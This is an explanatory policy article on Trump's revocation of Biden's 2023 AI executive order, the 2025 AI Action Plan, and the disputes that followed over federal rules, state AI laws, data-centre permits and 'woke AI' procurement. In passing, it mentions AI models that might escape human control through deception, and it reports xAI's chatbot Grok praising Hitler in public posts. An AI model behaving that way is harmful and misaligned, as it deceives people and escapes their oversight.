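# Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order and the 2025 AI Action Plan

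## Biden's AI order and what its revocation changed

On 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on artificial intelligence that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Three days later Trump signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy and gave White House advisers 180 days to write a plan for it. That plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, appeared on 23 July 2025 alongside three more executive orders. It recommends more than 90 actions for federal agencies, on matters ranging from building permits for data centres to the export of AI chips. Its backers hoped that removing rules would speed up AI development. People worried about large-scale harm from advanced AI feared that revoking Biden's order had removed important protections. Both groups tended to overstate how much that order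 had required of AI companies.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. A president can use one to set priorities, commission reports, or tell an agency to exercise a power that Congress has already granted, but not to repeal a statute, spend money Congress has not approved, or impose duties on private companies without a basis in existing law. The next president can cancel the order with a signature, but what agencies have already done under it is harder to undo. A regulation issued after public notice and comment normally stays in force until the agency goes through the same process to remove it, and engineers can keep using a technical guide after the order that called for it is revoked.

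### What Biden's order required

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) is 36 pages long and consists mostly of assignments to government departments. The main exception is section 4.2, in which Biden told the Commerce Secretary to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial readiness for war, to make some AI developers report to the government. The requirement applied to companies that were building, or planned to build, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks, or escaping human control through deception.

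Such a company had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from intruders. It also had to disclose who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run a copy) and how it guarded them. Finally, it had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

Biden's order provisionally applied the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a single site could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical peak, would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so about a month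 is more realistic.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about a fifth of the threshold, so a run of that size would not have required a report. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than four times the threshold. It was the first model to exceed the threshold in the dataset behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after the revocation, but the reporting duty had covered plans as well as finished models, so a developer preparing a run of that size had to report to the government well before release.

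Biden assigned the technical standards work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes measurement and engineering guidance. NIST had published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Biden gave it 270 days to add a companion guide for generative AI, another on secure software development, and guidelines for red-teaming. He also directed it to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology.

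Biden had the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, set rules for the government's own use of AI. Agencies have to follow the office's memos, and it issued two, one in March 2024 on using AI and one that October on buying it. Each agency was to appoint a chief AI officer. Agencies also had to follow minimum practices for systems that affected people's rights or safety. These could include checking the quality of the data, testing for discrimination, telling people that AI was in use and letting them appeal to a human.

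The order's civil rights and labour sections mostly called for reports and guidance. The Attorney General was to study AI in sentencing, parole and predictive policing. The housing department was to explain how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening software, and the Labor Department was to publish good practice for employers on job losses and staff monitoring. The binding law in these areas predated the order. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, for example, employers who used AI to track workers had to pay them for every hour worked, whether or not the order remained in force.

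### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January with one line in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The AI order is item (ggg) on a list that includes orders on climate, immigration and Covid-19. The list covered 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to a later order, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The opening statement of purpose in Executive Order 14148 criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. Trump also told two senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under the listed orders.

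The White House gave its reasoning on 23 January in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), known here as Order 14179. Trump declared it federal policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He directed his science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser to review every action taken under Biden's order and identify any that might hinder this policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. The advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan, and the budget office had 60 days to revise its two memos.

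Trump had already revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 when he signed Order 14179 on 23 January 2025. Many accounts credit Order 14179 with the revocation, an understandable mistake because Trump wrote in its first section that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But in section 5 he called Biden's order "the revoked Executive Order 14110", and the law firm Wiley had sent clients its alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) on 22 January. Wiley's lawyers also noted that Trump had so far left in place two orders from Biden's last weeks, one on building AI data centres and one on cybersecurity.

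### What ended, what changed and what survived

The reporting duty ended at once because it had never become a permanent rule. Commerce first collected the information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies over the threshold would have emailed the bureau every quarter about their plans for the next six months, then had 30 days to answer its questions. The rule was still not final when Biden left office, and a general freeze on new regulations then stopped it, as David Robusto of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation explained in *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected,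 and What Comes Next?* The freeze also stopped a companion proposal that would have made cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models on American hardware.

Commerce did not finish the rule before the new administration took office, so there was nothing to repeal. Undoing a finished rule would have required a new rulemaking. The Defense Production Act is still in force, and a later president could try the same approach.

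In April 2025, about ten days after the deadline, the budget office replaced its memos with two new ones. It kept the chief AI officers and merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into a single class of "high-impact" AI. Agencies still had to test these systems before use, monitor them and offer people a human review. The office dropped the separate instructions on equity and algorithmic discrimination. A federal official who wanted to use AI to decide benefit claims in 2026 therefore had to follow much of the same procedure as in 2024.

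The revocation did not affect the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce body that tests AI models, because, as Robusto pointed out, Commerce had set it up inside NIST under powers it already held. People commonly assumed that Biden's order had created the institute, which his administration announced a day or so later. Robusto also predicted that the institute would at least get a new name, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick also dropped "safety" from its mission and presented CAISI as industry's point of contact in government. CAISI kept the testing function, and its work would centre on voluntary testing for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on resisting foreign regulation of American companies.

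Most of the work finished under Biden's order survived its revocation. According to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, Biden's officials reported at the end of 2024 that agencies had met nearly all their deadlines, so most of the one-off assignments were complete before Trump could cancel them. NIST's risk framework predated the order and stemmed from a 2020 act of Congress, and NIST had already published the framework's companion for generative AI. Agencies also continued to publish lists of their AI uses under a statute and an order Trump had signed in December 2020. Biden's order had established the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which provides computing power to academic researchers. The pilot kept running after the revocation, and the Trump administration later endorsed it in the 2025 plan.

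### Was the revocation justified?

Biden's order placed little burden on companies in January 2025, although burden was what supporters of the revocation talked about most. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency quoted in The Washington Times (2025), welcomed the revocation because most of AI's problems "require an ability to innovate faster". But no company needed permission to train or release a model. In the Federal Register notice, Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all large technology firms, were over its thresholds, and that the paperwork would take the whole group 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

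The complaint is stronger as a forecast, since there were some grounds to expect heavier regulation to follow. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), by Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, had already objected to the use of computing thresholds, and a fixed threshold would have caught more companies every year. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Commerce could raise the threshold and had instructions to keep it up to date, but it had no obligation to keep the number of companies small. It could also ask follow-up questions about topics beyond those in the rule. In the same order, Biden had told officials to work towards making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure and had encouraged independent regulators to consider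 new rules.

The argument that Biden exceeded his authority is more serious. Scholars at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that he had stretched the Defense Production Act past its text and history, because Congress meant it for boosting production and stockpiling goods, and the reporting duty did neither. Some Republicans in Congress agreed. Commerce reasonably replied that the act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to assess the industrial base, and that the armed forces need to know whether the models they buy are reliable. Still, a duty to report safety tests every quarter is quite different from an occasional survey of an industry's capacity, and Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on the duty. Because the objection concerns who may impose such a duty, Congress could have met it by passing the same requirement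 as a statute.

In Order 14179, Trump also called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a theme that investors and founders on the tech right had pressed for some time. Biden's order gives some support to the charge of ideological bias. Its civil rights sections refer repeatedly to equity, its definition of red-teaming includes looking for "discriminatory outputs", and it told the budget office to advise agencies on safeguards against such outputs in the generative AI they used. But it did not require developers to give their models particular opinions. The pressure was indirect and fell mainly on companies that sold to the government.

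The best argument against the revocation is that federal officials lost a source of information in the same weeks that models were starting to cross the reporting threshold. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the reporting rule, it called the reports vital for knowing whether advanced models were reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for hostile states to misuse. Without the rule, officials depended on what developers chose to tell them under voluntary commitments, which sixteen companies had made to the Biden administration and could drop without penalty.

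The reports gave the government no power to stop a dangerous model, and because the Defense Production Act keeps companies' answers confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the 2024 survey taught officials anything new. On balance, the revocation removed a cheap source of warning but very little control, and it saved companies little money.

### How the administration wrote its plan

Order 14179 set a goal for the plan but did not specify its contents. In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for suggestions, and by the March deadline it had received more than 10,000 replies from individuals and from AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The plan came out one day after the order's 180-day deadline. Its signatories held the three posts that Trump had put in charge of it in January: Michael Kratsios, the science adviser; David Sacks,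 a venture capitalist and the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

The AI Action Plan has three "pillars": faster innovation, infrastructure at home, and diplomacy and security abroad. The first is the broadest. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, lists under it removing "red tape", supporting open models that anyone can download, and using AI more widely in government. The same pillar includes building a system for evaluating AI, which is close to what Biden had asked NIST to do.

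The plan has little legal force. It lists "recommended policy actions" for federal agencies, and companies can ignore them without breaking the law. The three orders Trump signed the same day bind agencies more firmly and set deadlines. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* notes that the Commerce Department had 90 days to set up a programme for AI exports. Most of the remaining recommendations needed an agency to rewrite a regulation or change the terms of a grant or contract. Overriding the AI laws that states had begun to pass would usually take an act of Congress.

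## Cutting federal rules, state AI laws and building permits

The 2025 AI Action Plan aimed to remove three obstacles for AI companies: federal regulations, state AI laws and slow building permits. Trump had the most control over federal regulations, since most federal agencies answer to him. He had the least control over state laws, which an executive order cannot repeal, and his administration met the most resistance there.

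### Federal rules and old settlements

The first recommendation in *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) is that the White House science office ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI. The office issued that request in September 2025. The plan also calls for the budget office to work with every agency to revise or repeal anything that hinders AI, including guidance documents and memos.

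There were fewer federal rules to cut than the plan's language suggests. Congress has never passed a general AI law, so the federal rules that slow AI down are mostly older ones for areas such as medical devices, vehicles and lending, written with human operators in mind. Changing them usually takes a full rulemaking. In Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump credited his officials with "updating existing Federal regulatory frameworks" but did not name a regulation they had changed.

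The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The plan called for a review of all FTC investigations from the Biden years, and of all the commission's final orders and settlements, to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the commission cancelled its settlement with Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. This was the FTC's first action to carry out the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

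One of Rytr's tools drafted customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving people the means to deceive shoppers, and of unfairly offering a service that could generate reviews with no regard for accuracy. Rytr settled and agreed not to sell any AI service that generates reviews or testimonials. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman under Trump.

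Ferguson and Mark Meador then voted 2–0 to lift the ban. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they wrote that a toolmaker can be liable for a customer's deception if it supplies deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to deceive. They found none of this in the 2024 complaint, which mentioned users who had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews but did not allege that anyone had published one. They also rejected the unfairness charge because, in their view, the complaint showed no likely injury to consumers.

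This is a respectable legal argument, though it is hard to think of an honest use for thousands of machine-written reviews. The old majority could have replied that Rytr had reason to know. The plan probably mattered less than the change of personnel. Ferguson had made much the same case in his 2024 dissent, where he compared Rytr to the makers of pencils and printers. He and Meador wrote that the plan "requires" the FTC's review, but it only recommends one.

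The FTC still went on to investigate AI companies. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

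A subpoena does not establish wrongdoing, and in the Rytr case the FTC had promised to keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law. But the commissioners were now using the same broad statute to question two of the leading developers about safety. In November the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). By the end of 2026, federal enforcement looked much stricter than the plan had led companies to expect.

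### From a moratorium to a funding threat

Congress had not passed a general AI law, and state legislatures had become the main source of new AI rules. Republicans in Congress first tried to block state rules through a budget bill. The version the House passed in May 2025 would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and a Senate redraft tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

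The plan, published three weeks later, contains a much milder version. It says agencies that award AI-related funding should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate", and limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". Read narrowly, this is common sense, since federal money for hospitals to try out a diagnostic system would be wasted in a state that forbids its use. The plan also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, check whether state AI laws interfere with its work. It would leave states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold innovation back too much, but it does not define "prudent", so a governor could not tell from the text which laws qualify.

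Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, went much further than the plan. It followed another failed attempt to pass a ban on state AI laws in Congress, this time in the annual defence bill. The order directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. S&P Global Market Intelligence traced the task force's creation to a memo of 9 January 2026. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. The order also directed agencies to consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it received the money. Unlike the plan, it did not require officials to consider whether a state's law would undermine the particular grant.

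The order does not override any state law, so the task force has to win in court. LawAI, a legal research institute, identifies two arguments that the order suggests. One is that the state laws unduly burden interstate trade. The Constitution gives Congress power over that trade, and courts infer from this that states may not unduly burden it. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farmers were in other states, and an AI developer making a similar complaint would have to overcome that ruling. The other argument is that existing federal regulations already override the state laws, but an administration that opposes federal AI regulation has few such regulations to cite.

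### What the order achieved in 2026

The broadband threat had stalled by autumn, and it gave the government little leverage while the money itself was held up. In June, roughly $20 billion of the $42 billion or so set aside for connecting rural areas was on hold, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Arielle Roth, who runs the programme, told a House subcommittee that guidance on spending it would come "this summer". In early September her agency said that more guidance was not coming soon, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). By the end of that month Commerce had repeatedly set and missed deadlines, and senators from both parties, including the Republicans Bill Cassidy and Susan Collins, were asking for answers, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds*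 (2026).

The order also required the FTC to explain by March when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs". The FTC issued only a proposal, in July. It argued that a company that secretly skews its system's answers for ideological ends may be deceiving customers, and that federal law overrides state laws requiring such skewing because they conflict with it. Its example was Colorado's act against algorithmic discrimination, but Colorado had already repealed the original law, as Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

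Two digital rights groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EPIC (2026) argued that obeying a consumer protection law is not deceptive, and EFF (2026) added that the FTC cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place. The proposal targets undisclosed objectives, so a company could apparently obey both the FTC and the state by telling its customers what it had adjusted and why.

The Justice Department has cautiously supported Elon Musk's company xAI in its lawsuit against Minnesota. xAI is challenging, on free speech grounds, a state law that took effect in August 2026 and bars websites and apps from letting users "nudify" images with AI. Operators face penalties of up to $500,000, even if they didn't know what the user was doing. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the department argued in a filing on 18 August that the law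 went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it took no side on whether the judge should block the law. The judge heard the case the next day and said he would rule soon. The department's choice of case is awkward because the AI Action Plan praises the federal law Trump signed against sexual deepfakes.

### One national rule or fifty

In Order 14365, Trump also asked his advisers to recommend a bill to Congress that would override state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The bill was to spare lawful state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026.

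In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would undergo an audit every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also write some existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) explained in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

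There is a good, though limited, case for a single rule. Developers cannot easily build a separate version of a model for each state, so the strictest large state ends up setting terms for people elsewhere who never voted for its legislators. Large companies can pay lawyers to track fifty sets of rules, but start-ups often can't, as Trump pointed out in Order 14365.

But it is an argument for a federal law, and Congress has not passed one. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them. California's frontier model law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the reporting requirement that Trump ended. Blocking the law without a federal replacement would leave the public with only what developers chose to disclose. The three-year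 exchange in the June draft is the more defensible version of preemption, because companies would have obligations to the government from the start.

In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to set comprehensive rules for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). New York's attorney general created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). EPIC had contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

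Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think a federal standard could follow. Such a standard would probably require more of companies than the "minimally burdensome" one Trump wanted.

### Faster permits for data centres

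The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. Leasing public land counts as a major action, and issuing a permit or lending money can too. A full impact statement may take two years, and a shorter assessment up to one. A categorical exclusion lets an agency skip both for a class of actions that normally have no significant effect, such as minor repairs. The plan recommends that agencies create new exclusions for data centres and use each other's existing ones where they can.

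Trump turned much of this into instructions on the day the plan came out, in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025). The order applies to data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, about as much as 80,000 American homes use on average. Factories and power projects that supply data centres can also qualify if they add that much demand or if their sponsors commit at least $500 million. Projects that protect national security qualify too, and four cabinet secretaries can add others.

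Suppose a company wants to spend $10 billion on a 500-megawatt data centre with its own gas plant, on Energy Department land that includes two acres of wetland. Before the order, the lease would probably have required a full environmental impact statement. Filling the wetland would have needed an individual permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, because the standard nationwide permit for commercial building covers no more than half an acre. Wildlife officials would have reviewed the project individually for its effect on endangered species. A federal loan could have triggered a separate environmental review.

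Under the order, the company's project can enter FAST-41, a process Congress created in 2015. A federal council coordinates the agencies involved and posts their deadlines on a public online dashboard. This speeds up the schedule without changing the legal standards. Wildlife officials can rely on a single consultation that covers common construction work on federal sites for ten years. A federal loan of less than $5 billion would not normally trigger a review, because the order presumes that funding below half of a project's cost gives the government no substantial control.

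The wetland may still delay the company. The plan suggests a nationwide permit for data centres that would cover a modern-sized site and not require developers to notify the Corps before starting work, but Trump ordered only a review of whether such a permit was necessary. Exclusions are also limited because they are for actions without significant effects. Projects qualify for help under the order by being very large, and a 500-megawatt complex with a gas plant is a poor fit for an exclusion. Agencies could more easily justify excluding smaller parts of the project, such as a site survey or an upgrade to an existing power line.

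The trade publication Data Center Frontier, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), called these changes "a radical shift" in data centre strategy. That description is fair for public land. Order 14318 also revoked Biden's January 2025 order on AI data centres, which had offered federal sites to developers who brought new clean power. But most data centres stand on private land, where the national environmental law often does not apply if the builder fills no wetland and takes no federal money. State and local officials issue most of the permits such a project needs, including the air permit for a gas plant, and the order cannot speed up county zoning decisions.

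This makes it hard to credit the order with what companies have built. The first big site of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Abilene, Texas, was already under construction in 2024. The order's most direct results on federal land came early. The day after Trump signed it, the Energy Department named four sites for data centres and power plants, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Before a data centre can run on one of these sites, a developer still has to win the lease, raise the money and find the power. In early December 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency set up a working group to advise companies on permits, according to Dentons' *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

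### Power, prices and water

Electricity is often a tighter limit than permits, and the plan is vaguest about it. It calls for keeping existing power stations from closing early, getting more out of existing lines, and connecting new "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn up on demand. It assigns none of its grid recommendations to a particular agency. Some of the work was already under way. In May 2025, days before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open, and the department kept renewing the order. That October, the energy secretary asked the federal power regulator to write rules for connecting very large users to the grid.

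The plan's most promising suggestion, which gets only one sentence, is that large users could manage their consumption when the grid is under strain. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power stations if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, with the cuts made at times of strain. A data centre that can pause some of its work for a few hours might therefore connect to the grid years sooner.

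Households have reason to worry about electricity prices in the meantime. In PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, the price of reserving power station capacity rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $329 for 2026–27, and the grid's independent monitor blamed data centres for much of the increase. Customers pay for this capacity through their bills whether or not they use AI. The plan promises an affordable grid but does not say who should pay for expanding it.

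The neglect of wind and solar makes the price problem worse. The plan names geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion as the new sources to embrace, and Order 14318 lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment among the projects it will help. Neither mentions wind or solar. Data centres run day and night, which is a real engineering reason to want power that does not depend on the weather. But the plan's purpose is speed, and the government's Energy Information Administration expected solar panels and batteries to make up 81% of the generating capacity added in 2025, largely because developers can build them quickly. Commercial fusion does not exist yet, and a new nuclear plant takes many years.

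Water is a more local problem. Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, which matters much more in dry regions than in wet ones. Separately, a nationwide permit with no advance notice would remove the Corps' chance to look at a particular stream or wetland before a builder fills it in. Afterwards, the Corps could only penalise the builder or order repairs.

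## Exports, "woke AI" and the influence of the tech right

Nearly every large AI company wanted faster permits and fewer state laws. The tech right, meaning the investors, founders and officials from the technology industry who back Trump, wanted these and other changes. Its best-known members include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and David Sacks, the White House adviser who co-signed the plan.

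### What the tech right asked for

In October 2023, the month Biden signed his AI order, Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called for vastly more energy, especially from nuclear fission. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (July 2024), he and Horowitz called bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups and promised to support politicians of either party who opposed such policy. Both men endorsed Trump that month.

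Part of their case against AI rules was that compliance costs weigh most on start-ups, an argument Trump later made against state laws. Andreessen Horowitz therefore wanted the government to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate how models are built. It also wanted developers to stay free to publish open models, and repeated much of this in its March 2025 comment on the plan.

Sacks also complained that chatbots had a left-wing bias, and he opposed a rule from Biden's last week in office that capped sales of AI chips to most of the world. He thought the caps would push friendly countries towards Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker. The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, so Trump's officials had scrapped both it and Biden's AI order before the plan came out.

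The plan met most of the remaining requests. It contains no licensing scheme, favours open models, and promises new power stations and action against state laws. Most of these ideas also had support well outside the tech right, so the overlap is weak evidence of who influenced whom, and the careers of the people who worked on the plan are better evidence.

### Who wrote it

Dean Ball was the plan's main staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Ball, a think-tank researcher, had joined the White House science office a few months earlier. Michael Kratsios, who ran that office, had worked for the investor Peter Thiel and later for Scale AI, which prepares training data. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) credits him with shaping the plan.

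Trump launched the plan at an event hosted by Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, and the Hill and Valley Forum. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* describes the forum as a bipartisan group concerned with technological competition from China. Industry leaders were pleased with the plan, and Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, called it "quite strong" in a statement collected by The American Presidency Project.

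Most of this team has since moved on. Ball left in August 2025. Sacks gave up his post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science advisers with Kratsios, and Andreessen joined the council. Krishnan left at the end of June to start an outside AI policy institution. Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff, ran AI policy for eight months, and staff upheavals later left a "void", according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. Trump had a new AI adviser by September, though Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, saw little reason to expect the appointment to change the debate on AI safety.

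### Open models

Anyone can run an open model on their own machines, so a hospital can use one without sending patient records to another company. But the developer cannot recall copies or stop people from removing the safeguards.

The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer", as Andreessen Horowitz wanted. This changed little in practice, because Biden's officials had studied open weights and advised in July 2024 that the government monitor the risks instead of restricting releases. By 2025, however, the competition had changed. That January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model nearly as good as the best American ones, and the plan accordingly treats open models as a way to spread American technology and values.

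Its practical suggestions are modest. One is a proper financial market for computing power. A start-up that needs a thousand chips for three weeks often has to sign a long contract with a large cloud company. With spot and forward markets like those for oil or wheat, it could buy those three weeks now or fix a price for later. The White House also wanted to encourage small businesses to adopt open models, but it did not promise to pay for training one.

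### "Woke AI" and federal contracts

On the day of the launch, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not skew its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

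That last exception makes the neutrality condition fairly easy to meet. A company that instructs its chatbot to show a mix of races whenever it draws a crowd can comply by disclosing the instruction, or other documents that reveal the judgment behind it. The order has no such exception for the truth-seeking condition. If a vendor breaks its contract and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

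Sacks publicly credited the conservative activist Christopher Rufo, known for his campaign against critical race theory, with helping to define "woke". The order's definition of DEI covers not only the distortion of facts about race or sex but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

Critics object that this imposes the government's own ideology, and the definition gives them a good argument. Suppose a federal economist asks a model why two groups earn different wages. An honest summary of the research would have to mention discrimination, and perhaps unconscious bias, even if only to say that scholars dispute its effects. The model could meet the truth-seeking condition and still use a concept that Trump listed as part of a dogma. All three of his examples of biased AI also lean left, though xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Hitler in public posts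 two weeks before he signed the order. The Pentagon announced a contract with xAI the week after those posts.

The administration replies that the order covers only what the government buys. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold privately. This is a strong legal answer, since any customer can specify what it wants, and courts mostly object when the government uses a contract to control what a company says elsewhere. It is weaker in practice, because developers may prefer to train one model for everybody, and the government is the world's largest buyer, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out. A vendor can limit the effect on other customers by giving federal users a separate set of instructions.

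The budget office's guidance came out on 11 December 2025, three weeks late, and was milder than the order. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restated the neutrality condition without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, its training or its data
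- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad answers

Most large developers already published much of this. For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of bias tests, such as tests that ask matching questions about the two parties. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

Agencies then had to write these terms into contracts. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a clause that also binds subcontractors, but exempted the contracts under which outside organisations run its national laboratories. It also requires officials to consider a system's civil rights implications before buying it, which would have been consistent with Biden's order. In October the Pentagon told its buyers that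 compliance was mandatory and gave them templates they could adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, retreated furthest. Its final clause, mandatory from 19 October 2026, drops most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and calls for vendors to make "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Palantir, a defence software company that Thiel co-founded, had asked the agency to withdraw the whole clause.

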